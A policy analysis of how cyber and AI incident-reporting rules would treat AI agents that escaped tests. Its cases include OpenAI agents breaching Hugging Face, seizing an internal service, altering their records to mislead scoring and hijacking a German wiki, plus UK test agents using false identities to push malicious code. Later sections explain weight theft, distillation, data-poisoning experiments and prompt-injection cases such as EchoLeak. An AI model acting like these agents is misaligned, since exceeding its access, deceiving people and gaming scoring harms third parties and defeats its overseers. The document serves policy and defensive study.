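- **5 July:** OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software service, and took the service offline. It resumed the tests two days later.
- **11–13 July:** The agents broke into Hugging Face.
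- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the attack and said it had told law enforcement. It knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.
- **19 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents again.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the attackers and told Hugging Face so.
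- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

### How each rule would classify it

The table applies the main rules and proposals to these facts. Only SB 53 and the European rules applied in July 2026.

| Rule | Who would report | Reportable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Hugging Face | Probably | An attacker without authority controlled live servers and copied private data |
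| CIRCIA, as proposed | OpenAI | Doubtful | The stolen data was not on OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI had itself started the agents that took over its own |
| NIS2 | Hugging Face, if the directive covers it | Probably | The stolen credentials could have done considerable damage to others |
| California's SB 53 | OpenAI | No, according to state officials | Nobody was hurt, and the deception category also requires increased catastrophic risk |
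| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | OpenAI | Disputed | One of the two models was unreleased, and none of the harms listed in the Act clearly followed |
| EU Code of Practice | OpenAI, as a signatory | Probably, within five days | It was a serious cyberattack, though the Code can't widen the Act |
| Moran's bill in Congress | OpenAI, if the Secretary of Commerce designated it | Probably, within seven days | The models gained access they were not supposed to have |
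| The Frontier Act, a House text | OpenAI | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" | The text requires no injury |
| Federal practices of October 2026 | OpenAI | A control incident, but reporting is voluntary | The agents took significant actions that nobody had instructed |

Under Moran's bill, OpenAI could try to use the testing exception for the prototype, but the test provoked attacks on practice targets, not on another company. The exception doesn't cover models in production, so it would be harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol.

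### CIRCIA from both sides

The breach would fairly clearly count under CISA's proposal, provided Hugging Face is large enough for the rule to cover it or supplies the federal government. An attacker who has administrator access and copies private data has caused a substantial loss of confidentiality. The test is whether the attacker had lawful authority, which Hugging Face had not given, so it doesn't matter that the attacker was a group of AI agents or that no criminal had sent them.

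Hugging Face also wouldn't have to identify the attacker first. It wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. If it first had good reason to believe there had been an intrusion on the Monday, its 72 hours would have run out on the day it went public.

CIRCIA concerns what happens to an organisation's own systems, so OpenAI would not have to report the damage at Hugging Face, even after it learned that its agents had caused it. The Modal customer might not have to report either. The agents got into its application, but the test for attacks through a supplier requires a compromised supplier, and Modal was not compromised. The customer would have to report only if its own loss was substantial.

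The agents also harmed OpenAI's systems. They had taken over the internal software service by 5 July, and on 19 July agents in other test runs gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud computing. If an outsider had done this, OpenAI would almost certainly have had a substantial incident to report.

But OpenAI had started these agents, given them access to the service and told them to hack a practice target, so it could claim CISA's exception for good-faith security tests that go wrong. A human tester who was told to attack one server and also attacked another would have gone beyond the request and might lose the exception. It isn't clear how this applies to an AI agent, because CISA wrote the exception with people in mind. OpenAI could argue that its staff acted in good faith throughout, which is probably true. CISA could answer that the agents, not the staff, took over the service.

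### California's deception category

Three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, so Arnold and Llerena think only the fourth could apply to OpenAI. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the answer would be the same under their laws once they are in force.

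When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything or had simply used every available means to solve the task. A month later, METR reported that some agents had altered parts of their own records to mislead the test's scoring system. This makes the case for deception considerably stronger, although the alterations were small. A scoring system also may not be part of a developer's "controls or monitoring", since it is there to mark the test.

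The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI. Its test was designed to measure hacking ability against a specific target. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, the test wasn't designed to bring out deception, and nobody anticipated an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena consider catastrophic risk the hardest part of the definition to meet. The law counts autonomous cyberattacks among the ways a model can cause a catastrophe, but they think a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries is too remote from death or damage on the scale the law requires. One could reply that OpenAI itself called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident", and that agents able to take over a technology platform in a weekend could do far more damage elsewhere.

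Even if that reply is right, the same conduct has to meet every part of the definition. The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence of increased risk, but it was not a deception of OpenAI. Altering the records may have been one, but the changes were small and meant to win a better test score, so they are weak evidence of catastrophic risk. A regulator would have to connect the two, for example by arguing that agents that falsify their records could conceal a later attack.

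California, by contrast, said the case fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Given the law's wording, the officials are probably right. Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Newsom made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047 and settling for a narrower law.

### Whether EU law reaches an unreleased model

OpenAI told the European AI Office about the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service (quoted from the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act as amended this summer, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI hadn't planned a real-world test, but its agents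 did act on a real company's systems.

Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. He adds that the reporting duty in Article 55 applies only to providers of models already on the market. He thinks this gap is built into the law, since companies run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by comparison, independent investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

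Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, disagree about this case. They hold that the Act did require a report but may not require one for future incidents.

The facts partly support this distinction, because Küsters discusses only an unreleased model and the attack involved two models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 agents ran code on one of Hugging Face's live servers and copied rows from a private dataset. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, OpenAI was not testing it before release, and Article 2(8) would not exempt that part of the breach. OpenAI could reply that it had tested the model with reduced safeguards, so this was not the product its customers used. That reply seems weak, since Article 55 applies to models and removing a filter doesn't make it a different model.

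If OpenAI's next breach involved only a prototype, no released model would bring the case under Article 55, even if the victim lost exactly what Hugging Face lost. OpenAI would then have to report the breach only if running a model inside the company counts as placing it on the market or putting it into service.

A breach by a developer's own AI agents might count. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, including testing of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in house is outside the Act. But Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks lawmakers would need to update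 the Act if the exemption covers agents that escape from a test.

Küsters's complaint is fair, because a company has to decide within days whether to report and can't do that if the regulator will interpret the exemption only afterwards. He proposes that the Commission settle the matter in the Code of Practice, in guidance on Article 55 or through a separate reporting channel. Guidance would be the quickest, but a company could challenge it in court if its reading of the exemption departed too far from the text.

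A ruling that the Act covers internal models would not settle whether the breach caused harm. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, so the breach did not clearly cause any of the harms listed in Article 3(49). A lawyer could argue that copying the code and data harmed property, but the test in the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems is whether property remains fit for use, and copying a file leaves the original usable.

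The Code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach fits the facts much better. The limit would have ended on 25 July if counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If counted from 5 July, when OpenAI found the takeover of its own service, it would have ended on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices. So the Commission was still collecting fairly basic facts four months after the breach.

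### The German wiki

Another OpenAI case shows how much can depend on what a company calls an event. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a disused German-language wiki to pass messages to one another. They made about 18,000 posts over two months, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the activity and made it public. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning the models had behaved in ways their developer didn't intend. Reuters had already reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about it weeks before they said anything.

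Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but wouldn't say when. TNW notes that nobody has explained which duty OpenAI filed it under.

If OpenAI had recorded the episode as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code would have given it five days to report. The episode had no obvious deadline as a case of misalignment, because nobody had stolen anything and nobody had shown measurable harm. Whether OpenAI had to report the 18,000 posts quickly could therefore depend on which of its teams dealt with them first.

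MLex described the episode as a hacking incident, but that label is debatable. The site was communally edited, and if anyone was free to post there, the agents may not have needed to break in. A security engineer could reasonably conclude that nothing was compromised. The site's owner might disagree after finding 18,000 messages from the agents.

OpenAI handled the two cases very differently. It announced its role in the Hugging Face breach the day after discovering it, but by then Hugging Face had made the breach public and told law enforcement. The owner of a disused wiki was much less likely to notice an intrusion or complain about it. *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour when it happens in training, testing or use. That is true, but a company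 doesn't need a standard to tell a website's owner that its software has taken over the site.

A rule could make the label less important by requiring a report whenever a developer's agent does something significant on another party's system without permission, whether the company considers it a security problem or a fault in the model. The wiki case would probably meet that test, because permission to edit a page doesn't include permission to turn the whole site into a private message service.

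### Tests run by other organisations

OpenAI ran the Hugging Face test itself, so it had all the records. It is harder to say who should report when another organisation tests the model. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic's Claude models reached outside systems during security tests, and the company blamed weaknesses in a third party's testing environment.

The developer, the testing company and the owners of the outside systems could each have known something the others didn't. CIRCIA would require the victims to report the incident. SB 53 and Article 55 put that duty on the developer, who might learn of the incident only when the testing company mentions it. A contract can require the testing company to tell the developer, but a law that counts the reporting deadline from when the developer discovers the incident gives neither company a reason to look quickly.

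The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. Between 25 and 28 July, its test agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent created false identities and tried to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. The Institute contained the incident within about an hour and published a report on 4 August.

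The attempt against the software developer involved deception in the ordinary sense, and the Institute considered it the first case of AI deception at this level aimed at real people. But it would not fit California's deception category, which requires a model to deceive the company that made it. CIRCIA would not cover it either unless the malicious code had got through and done substantial damage. The Institute published its findings anyway, which is easier for a public body than for a company whose own product was responsible.

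### Intent, loss or control

The disagreement over these cases is about whether a rule should depend on what the attacker intended, what the victim lost or what the developer failed to control.

Intent is a poor basis for a reporting duty when the attacker is an AI agent. OpenAI first said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. After studying about 1,300 transcripts, METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. It also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. That would be good evidence of deliberate wrongdoing by a human employee, but researchers may argue for years about what it means in a model. A company with 72 hours to report can't wait for them to agree.

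The victim's loss is easier to establish. Hugging Face could judge what the attackers had reached before it knew who they were, and a rule based on loss treats the victim of an AI agent like the victim of any other intruder. But this rule would exclude the British case, where the attempt failed, and probably the wiki. Victims also can't explain the cause in their reports. On 16 July, Hugging Face told the public and law enforcement nearly everything it knew, but nobody could have learned from its announcement that the attackers came from OpenAI.

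A criterion based on the developer's loss of control would cover all these cases, and the federal practices of October 2026 come close to that. Their definition of a control incident doesn't require a victim or depend on what the agent was trying to achieve. The developer usually has the records needed to apply this definition, except when someone else is testing the agent.

The main objection to counting these breaches is that agents often exceed their limits. Arnold and Llerena cite earlier work by METR in which models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt counted as a loss of control, a large developer might have to file reports daily, and a report of another incident like the one at Hugging Face could easily get lost among them.

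A narrower duty could require a prompt report only when an agent acts without permission on a system that belongs to somebody else. A developer can usually check this from its records without estimating damage or deciding whether a model meant to deceive anyone. This test would have applied on 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach, when OpenAI's agents found other people's Hugging Face login tokens online and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. But around the same time, one of its teams noticed that agents were reaching the internet when they shouldn't, and a duty to report might have made that team find out where they had gone.

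This narrower test would miss the takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July, because the agents had seized the company's own service. That takeover was arguably the clearest warning OpenAI had. Lawmakers could add the takeover of a developer's internal systems to the events that developers must report promptly, and leave lesser lapses for periodic reports.

The developer's duty to report would have to apply alongside the victim's. Hugging Face would report what it had lost, and OpenAI would report what its agents had done. In July the two companies linked their investigations only because OpenAI found the stolen credentials and asked Hugging Face about them. An agency that received both reports could connect them even if the developer did not contact the victim.

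## When copying or gaining access to a model counts

After the July breach, Hugging Face could list the repositories and credentials it had lost. A developer that loses a model may find it harder to say what has gone, because people use "model theft" for four different events:

- copying the model's weights;
- taking the code or know-how behind its training;
- using a restricted model without permission;
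- distillation, which here means collecting a model's answers through the ordinary interface and training another model on them.

The taker gains something different in each case, and the developer can cut off only some takers, so a single threshold is unlikely to suit all four cases.

### Copying the weights

Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing and data, and the weights hold the result. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited a reported cost of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. It put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

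In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on models whose weights anyone can download "effectively meaningless". Safeguards would be no stronger on a stolen copy, which the developer can't get back.

An outsider who copies weights from a developer's servers has plainly breached a system. An employee who takes home a copy of weights he handles at work hasn't broken in, but he has no authority to take them, so the ordinary test of acting "without lawful authority" would probably cover him too.

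No theft of frontier weights from a leading developer has been publicly confirmed. The nearest cases are leaks. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, in which the developer permanently lost control of one of the best models of its time, citing reports about Meta in March 2023 and Mistral in January 2024. The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. According to RAND, most advanced attackers go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

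### RAND's five security levels

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and asked experts which attackers could manage each. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs;
- **SL2:** professional hackers making opportunistic attempts;
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and the developer's own employees;
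- **SL4:** most standard operations by leading state-backed groups;
- **SL5:** top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Each level adds measures to the one below. At SL3, for example, authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy them, which gives the developer time to notice.

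Work since 2024 has concentrated on the top level, SL5. IFP's essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND report co-author Sella Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March, gives detailed requirements for buildings, staff and supply chains as well as networks.

The levels grade defences, so they can't show whether a given theft is serious. They can help narrow down the suspects when nobody knows who the thief is. If someone steals the weights of a developer at SL1, almost anyone could have done it. If the developer claims SL4, either a very capable state was responsible or the defences were worse than the company believed, and a government would want to know in both cases.

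### A copied model that has harmed nobody

Suppose a developer in California finds, at 9 a.m. on a Monday, that someone has copied the complete weights of its best model over the past three weeks. The thief is unknown and nobody has been hurt. The developer sells the model in Europe and has signed the Code of Practice.

| Rule | Must it report? | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| India's CERT-In directions, if they apply to the company | Probably | Monday, 3 p.m. |
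| NIS2, if the directive covers the company | Probably | Tuesday, 9 a.m., with a fuller report by Thursday |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Probably | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, as a signatory | Saturday |
| Moran's bill, if passed and the company is designated | Yes | The following Monday |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Disputed, because no listed harm has followed | "Without undue delay" |
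| California's SB 53 | Only if death or injury results | 15 days after discovering that it has |
| New York from 2027, Illinois from 2028 | Only if death or injury results | 72 hours, counted in the same way as California's |

The rules for ordinary cyber incidents work surprisingly well when someone copies or gains access to a model. They don't mention model weights, but their drafters had in mind events like copying a valuable file from a server. Their coverage is weak, though, because CIRCIA's rule isn't final and NIS2 has no sector for AI developers.

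The state laws on frontier models work worst in this case, although legislators wrote them for companies like this one. California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer learns that the theft resulted in a death or injury, which it may never learn.

A defender of the harm requirement could reply that Monday's report would contain very little, because the developer doesn't know who has the model or what they want it for. But even a report with few details would let an agency warn other developers, who may have the same intruder in their networks and could still stop him.

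*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions that together justify acting before anyone is harmed: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting damage. The copied model clearly meets the first and third conditions. Whether it meets the second depends on what a thief could do with it that they couldn't already do with a free model. According to CBS News, the Chinese developer Moonshot says its downloadable Kimi K3 still trails the best American models but outperforms some of them at certain tasks. The theft of a model no better than Kimi K3 would embarrass its developer but wouldn't give the thief much.

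The thief's identity hardly affects whether the developer must report the theft, but it affects the response much more, because a rival company, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service would use the model differently. If the thief is one of the developer's own AI agents, the theft would count as a control incident under the federal practices of October 2026.

The rules diverge further if the thief copied an encrypted file without the key, or if the developer cut him off after 40% of the file. In either case he probably can't run the model, so the developer could argue that it had suffered no substantial loss of confidentiality and owed no report under CIRCIA. Moran's bill would still require a report if the attempt had a credible prospect of success. Supporters of near-miss reporting would want one regardless.

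### Taking training secrets

RAND's companion study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), covers what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that stolen weights give a thief one model he can use at once, while stolen insights help him build many. They report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A thief who stole eight months of that progress could reach the same performance with about half the computing.

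A training method is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, although he could sell it to someone who has them. Its value also falls once other researchers find the same method, which may take weeks or years.

Theft of secrets is much harder to notice than theft of weights. The most valuable ideas can be short enough to pass on in conversation, so there may be no unusual download to detect. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human routes, such as careless talk at a party or a conference, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. An engineer who describes a training method to a friend at another company may break an employment contract or trade-secret law, but the cyber rules don't apply because nobody has breached a computer system.

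Cyber incident reporting rules can apply when secrets leave through a network. In 2023 an intruder got into an internal forum at OpenAI. The company didn't report the intrusion, and the public learned of it only from a 2024 New York Times story. Under CISA's later proposal, such an intrusion could count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, depending on what the intruder read. It would not fall under California's theft category, even if someone were eventually hurt, because that category covers model weights and not the knowledge of how to produce them.

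This omission is defensible because researchers take ideas with them whenever they change jobs, and a duty to report each suspected leak would produce more accusations than useful warnings. A narrower duty could cover break-ins to the systems where a developer keeps its training code and research notes. The developer can confirm a break-in without first deciding how much each idea was worth.

### Using a restricted model without permission

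On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model that it did not plan to release generally. It gave more than 40 technology firms and other institutions access for defensive work, according to Tech Brew (2026). A small group of outsiders on Discord, a chat service, gained access the same day.

Bloomberg reported this two weeks later. One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's web address from what it knew of Anthropic's habits. Some of that knowledge came from an earlier hack of Mercor, a startup that helps train AI, according to Fortune (2026). The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. The group had reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence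 that its own systems were affected.

The outsiders could use the model but did not have a copy of it, so Anthropic could end their access. They would still have kept anything they had already produced with it, such as a list of flaws in a bank's software if they had asked for one.

It isn't clear that the group breached a system in the legal sense. Guessing a web address is very different from breaking encryption, and one member may have had a valid login for other work. Still, the group had no permission to use this model. CISA's fourth test, which covers unauthorised access through a supplier and has no minimum level of harm, might apply if the vendor had been compromised, but would be harder to apply if the vendor had been careless. SB 53 would not apply, because using a model doesn't give access to its weights and no injury followed.

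The other documented case of 2026 involved more money but probably less danger. In March, attackers stole an API key from METR, the organisation that later studied the Hugging Face breach. An API key is a code that lets software use a model over the internet. The attackers used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The developer had supplied the credits free, so METR didn't receive a bill that would have alerted it. METR's staff were also used to strange error messages because they often ran large tests, The Stack reports.

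The key gave access only to public models, which the attackers could have paid to use, and METR (2026) believes they reached no sensitive information. A threshold based on financial loss would rank this theft of service above the Mythos case. A better threshold would depend on whether the developer had restricted the model because of what it can do. If so, any outsider's use would be worth reporting promptly, and the developer could add how long the access lasted and which prompts were used after reviewing its logs.

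### Is distillation a security incident?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers got access through resellers that run large networks of false accounts. They sent carefully written prompts, collected the answers and used them as training material. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, and had it grade answers, which is useful for training a model by trial and error. The average account had about 700 exchanges, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic noticed the campaigns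 because the prompts were repetitive and many accounts acted in a coordinated way, and traced them to the three companies through technical data attached to the requests.

These are Anthropic's findings about its competitors, published in a post that also argues for limits on chip exports to China. Anthropic says industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms, but only in some of the cases.

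The argument for calling this a **breach of contract** is that each account asked questions and received answers, which is the service Anthropic sells. Nobody copied the weights or changed the model. Developers also routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. It is improper here because the developer's terms forbid it, and a company can rewrite its terms whenever it likes. If breaking them were enough for a security incident, companies could use incident reports to bring regulators into commercial disputes.

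Those who call distillation a security incident focus on what the developer lost. The NIST taxonomy classifies model extraction as a privacy attack, and RAND includes distillation among its 38 ways to steal a model. The loss is permanent because banning the accounts doesn't recover the answers already collected. Anthropic also says the copied models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. That is plausible, but Anthropic's post describes no tests of those models.

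Some members of Congress favour stronger language. In April Representative Bill Huizenga proposed sanctions on Chinese and Russian entities that use improper methods to copy American models, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The House's China committee called in a report for the Commerce Department to treat the practice as "industrial espionage". In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. These proposals mainly concern punishment, but a government can require a report without deciding on a penalty.

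Using false accounts to gain access to a model is a firmer basis for a reporting duty than copying the model. A customer that distils a model under its own name has broken a contract, and the developer can sue. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false identities to get around an access ban has gained access by fraud, which the developer can recognise without knowing what the company did with the model's answers.

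A rule would still need some measure of scale, but counting accounts or exchanges works badly. A threshold of 1,000 accounts would have excluded Moonshot's campaign, which used only hundreds of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges. A threshold of one million exchanges would have excluded DeepSeek's campaign, whose prompts were among the most carefully targeted. Account numbers can also overstate the scale of distillation, because one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests.

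The measure closest to the actual loss is the share of the original model's advantage that the copy recovers:

*R = (copy's score after distillation − its score before) ÷ (original's score − copy's score before)*

If a rival model scored 40 on a test before distillation and 64 afterwards, and the original scores 70, then *R* is 24 ÷ 30, or 80%. But the developer rarely knows the rival's earlier score, and the rival may have improved for other reasons. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, credit DeepSeek's results at least partly to innovations in its algorithms. If the rival's own research would have raised its score to 55, distillation added only nine points. The developer also usually can't test the rival model until its release.

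How much capability the copier recovered is therefore a poor trigger for a report, though it could be useful in a later assessment. A workable trigger would treat the whole campaign as one event. Europe's DORA rules make financial firms combine related incidents with the same root cause, and Gomez and colleagues recommend following that precedent for AI. The developer would report once it had good evidence that one actor was behind a set of fraudulent accounts and was systematically collecting training material. It would report sooner if the actor was prompting for abilities that the developer restricts, such as hacking.

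Responding quickly has some value. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation with one another. A smaller developer outside that arrangement might not learn that the same accounts were also targeting its model.

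## When poisoned data or an injected prompt becomes an incident

A system can keep working normally after data poisoning or a prompt injection. A poisoned model may pass all its owner's tests, and an assistant that has just sent a confidential file to a stranger may answer the next question correctly. The company running the system may learn of the attack months later, or only from an outsider. The company then has to decide whether it has had an incident or only found a weakness, and when the reporting period began.

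### Where tampering can enter

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of text, most of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. In fine-tuning, the model learns how to behave from a smaller set of chosen examples. Outside contractors often supply some of these examples, and a contractor could be working for an attacker, though there is less research on how practical that would be.

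Many companies download a model instead of training one. If someone tampered with it beforehand, the company gets the hidden behaviour too and may have no training data to inspect.

Attackers can also tamper with the reference documents a system looks up before it answers, such as a company's repair manuals. An altered manual changes the system's answers but not the model, so the company can stop the bad answers by restoring the manual. A poisoned model, by contrast, usually needs retraining or replacement.

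### What the poisoning experiments found

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, even 0.1% is an impractical amount of text to poison. Souly's team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Larger models generally received more text, and each model received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The planted behaviour was easy to measure and fairly harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish when its input contained a particular phrase, and write normally otherwise.

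The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the attack was just as effective. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. The number of poisoned examples determined success even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

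The study doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. The largest model was small compared with frontier models, and the planted behaviours were simple. The researchers also didn't test whether these behaviours would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In one of their smaller experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened the planted behaviour.

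Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) fill part of this gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of three models, then used clean data to train each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker when a trigger appeared. With a trigger made of ordinary text, the largest agent, at 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With a trigger made of rare characters, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%.

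These results don't confirm the finding about 250 documents, because Hu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned text and gave every model the same 100 billion tokens. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as many as Souly's 250 documents contained. But the lowest share Hu tried came to about 500,000 tokens, close to Souly's amount, and the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model at that level.

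The more important result for a reporting rule may be that the poisoned agents almost never produced the command without the trigger and scored about as well as clean models on standard tests. A company that finds tampered training data therefore can't rule out an effect by running its usual tests. The electricity company discovered its altered forecasting model by comparing files, but that may not help if the data was poisoned before training, because the approved version of the model would itself be poisoned.

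Both teams worked in laboratories, and neither study shows that anyone has poisoned a product in public use. Gomez and Machado assessed ten cases, one of which was an effort to seed AI training data with propaganda. But publishing propaganda where developers may collect it doesn't prove that it changed any model's behaviour.

### Why models follow injected instructions

Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers know how to prevent this because databases distinguish commands from data, so a program can mark text from the form as data and the database will never run it.

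In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A language model has no separate place for commands, so it receives the developer's instructions and everyone else's text as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. If a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, a candidate can hide a line in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model may do so.

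Developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection by training a model to prioritize its real instructions or by marking outside text as data. But David C thinks prompt injection may never be preventable in the way SQL injection is. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an attacker can trick it into using permissions the attacker doesn't have. He advises limiting what the model can do. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers shouldn't have access to tools that nobody would give a stranger.

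If he is right, being open to prompt injection can't be the test for an incident, because nearly every company whose model reads outside text would then have a permanent incident. Counting attempts would work little better, since anyone can hide an instruction in a CV. A usable test has to depend on what the model did after it read the injected text.

### EchoLeak and the Cline release

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's emails and documents. An attacker could get Copilot to disclose confidential data by sending an employee a single email containing instructions for it, and the employee did not have to click on anything. The security company Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison (2025), and Microsoft released a fix in May. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) in June that customers were unaffected.

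Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call the attack the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system. "Exploit" here means a working attack, whether or not a criminal used it. Aim's researchers built this one. Willison says attacks of the same general type had already appeared in a dozen products.

On the public evidence, EchoLeak was a serious vulnerability but not an incident. That judgement relies on Microsoft's word, because outsiders can't search the company's records for signs that anyone exploited the flaw before Aim found it.

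On 21 December 2025, Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, set up a Claude-based agent to sort the public's reports of problems with its software. The agent could run commands, and anyone with an account on GitHub, the site that hosts Cline's code, could write a report for it to read. The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger and told Cline on 1 January 2026, but the company didn't act until he published his findings on 9 February.

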